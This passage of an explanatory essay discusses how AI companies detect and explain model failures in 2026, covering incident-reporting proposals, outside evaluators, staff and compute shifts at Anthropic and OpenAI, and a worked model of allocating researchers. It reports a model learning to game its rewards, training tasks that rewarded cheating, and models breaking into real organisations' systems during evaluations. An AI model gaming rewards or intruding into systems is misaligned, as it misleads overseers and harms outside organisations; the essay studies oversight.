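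Strauss and colleagues propose rules similar to those for reporting financial trades. For high-risk uses, companies would supply event logs with privacy protections, records of what the system did at each step, and a description of each model's version, training methods and known limits. Verified academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that reported honestly would get some protection from lawsuits, as banks do when they report suspicious payments.

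The description of each model is the most interesting part for anyone trying to explain failures. If a failure became common only in models trained in a certain way, outsiders could notice the pattern and then test it on an open model. At the moment they can usually do only the testing.

The other remedy is to have outsiders test the models. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have all tested the company's models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two government bodies with having "materially improved the security" of its systems. Outside testers like these mostly look for weaknesses in a finished model or its safeguards.

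OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire goes further, because it covers training data and monitoring systems as well as models. With that access, evaluators working inside a company can investigate whether a particular training run taught a model to misbehave, and see how staff respond to alerts. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have asked why the ExploitGym run was still going.

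There are few embedded evaluators, though, and they may be unable to publish what they learn. In that case, their work makes the company safer without informing researchers elsewhere.

### What moved in 2026

The largest documented shift of staff began before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that started in early April, after its security team decided that exposure to attack was growing faster than the company's defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from pre-training and RL to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

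This shows that a company can move many people off its products. But the move was temporary, and they mainly worked on protecting systems, not explaining models. Anthropic says the effort also missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where its models broke into real organisations' systems.

The same month, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL training environments, the practice tasks it uses to train its models, for about a month. Staff had been producing the tasks faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to complete, and put them back only after repairs. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to game its rewards.

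The decision to stop work for a month over faulty exercises depended on research, although it looks like routine quality control. Experiments on reward hacking suggest that cheating on such exercises can make a model misbehave elsewhere, and a developer that didn't believe this would have much less reason to stop.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. The Free Press Journal reported in August that the company was giving more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises only to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research, and gives no figure beyond the 20% overhead for monitoring. It also says that the company's new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

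After OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure systems on 7 August, the compute for models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week, according to figures OpenAI later published, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that these models had been using roughly a quarter of the total compute, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

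So restricting one model mostly moved its chips to other models. Some of that work may have been safety research, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because the figures are sorted by model, not by purpose. A company that wants a pause to produce more safety research has to assign the spare chips to it, because other teams will want them.

### Where the next researcher should go

Suppose a company's models have 100 serious undiscovered faults. Sixty would show up in the logs. The other 40 are too rare or too well hidden to show up there, so people can find them only by running experiments or studying the models' internals. Each person who works on the logs finds a quarter of the visible faults that remain. The hidden faults are harder to find, so each person who looks for them finds only a tenth of those that remain.

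| People already doing that work | Faults the next person finds in the logs | Faults the next person finds by experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The company should put its first five people on the logs. A sixth person would find 3.6 more faults in the logs but 4 by running experiments, so the sixth should run experiments. By then the log team will have found about 46 faults and experiments will have found none, so a manager who judged each approach by its record would mistakenly hire another person for the logs.

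The answer also depends on how much harm the faults do. If each hidden fault did ten times as much harm as a visible one, the first ten people should all look for hidden faults before anyone reads the logs. An outside funder should pay for experiments unless it can get its researchers access to the logs.

The example oversimplifies by treating the two kinds of work as independent. People who read logs find odd behaviour for experimenters to explain, and an experimenter who never sees a log may spend a year on a failure that hardly ever happens. A company therefore gains more from its first experimenter if it already has a good log team.

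Outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies to a company, because companies don't publish how many people work on their logs. Given their incentives, they probably have plenty of people looking for faults that annoy customers and too few looking for harm that customers don't complain about. Academic research seems to focus too much on interpretability and too little on deployed systems. Silva counted 761 papers on interpretability, so one more is likely to add less than a good study of how a deployed system affects its users, if the researcher can get the data.

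AI agents may change the division of effort by doing much of the work themselves. The Next Web reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for each day of human work. But more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If agents can run experiments cheaply, the value of an additional person shifts from running experiments towards judging whether the results are right.

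Anthropic had already run short of such people by the spring. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but a person had to decide on each one, and the flags came in faster than staff could handle them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and the model kept training on the faulty task.
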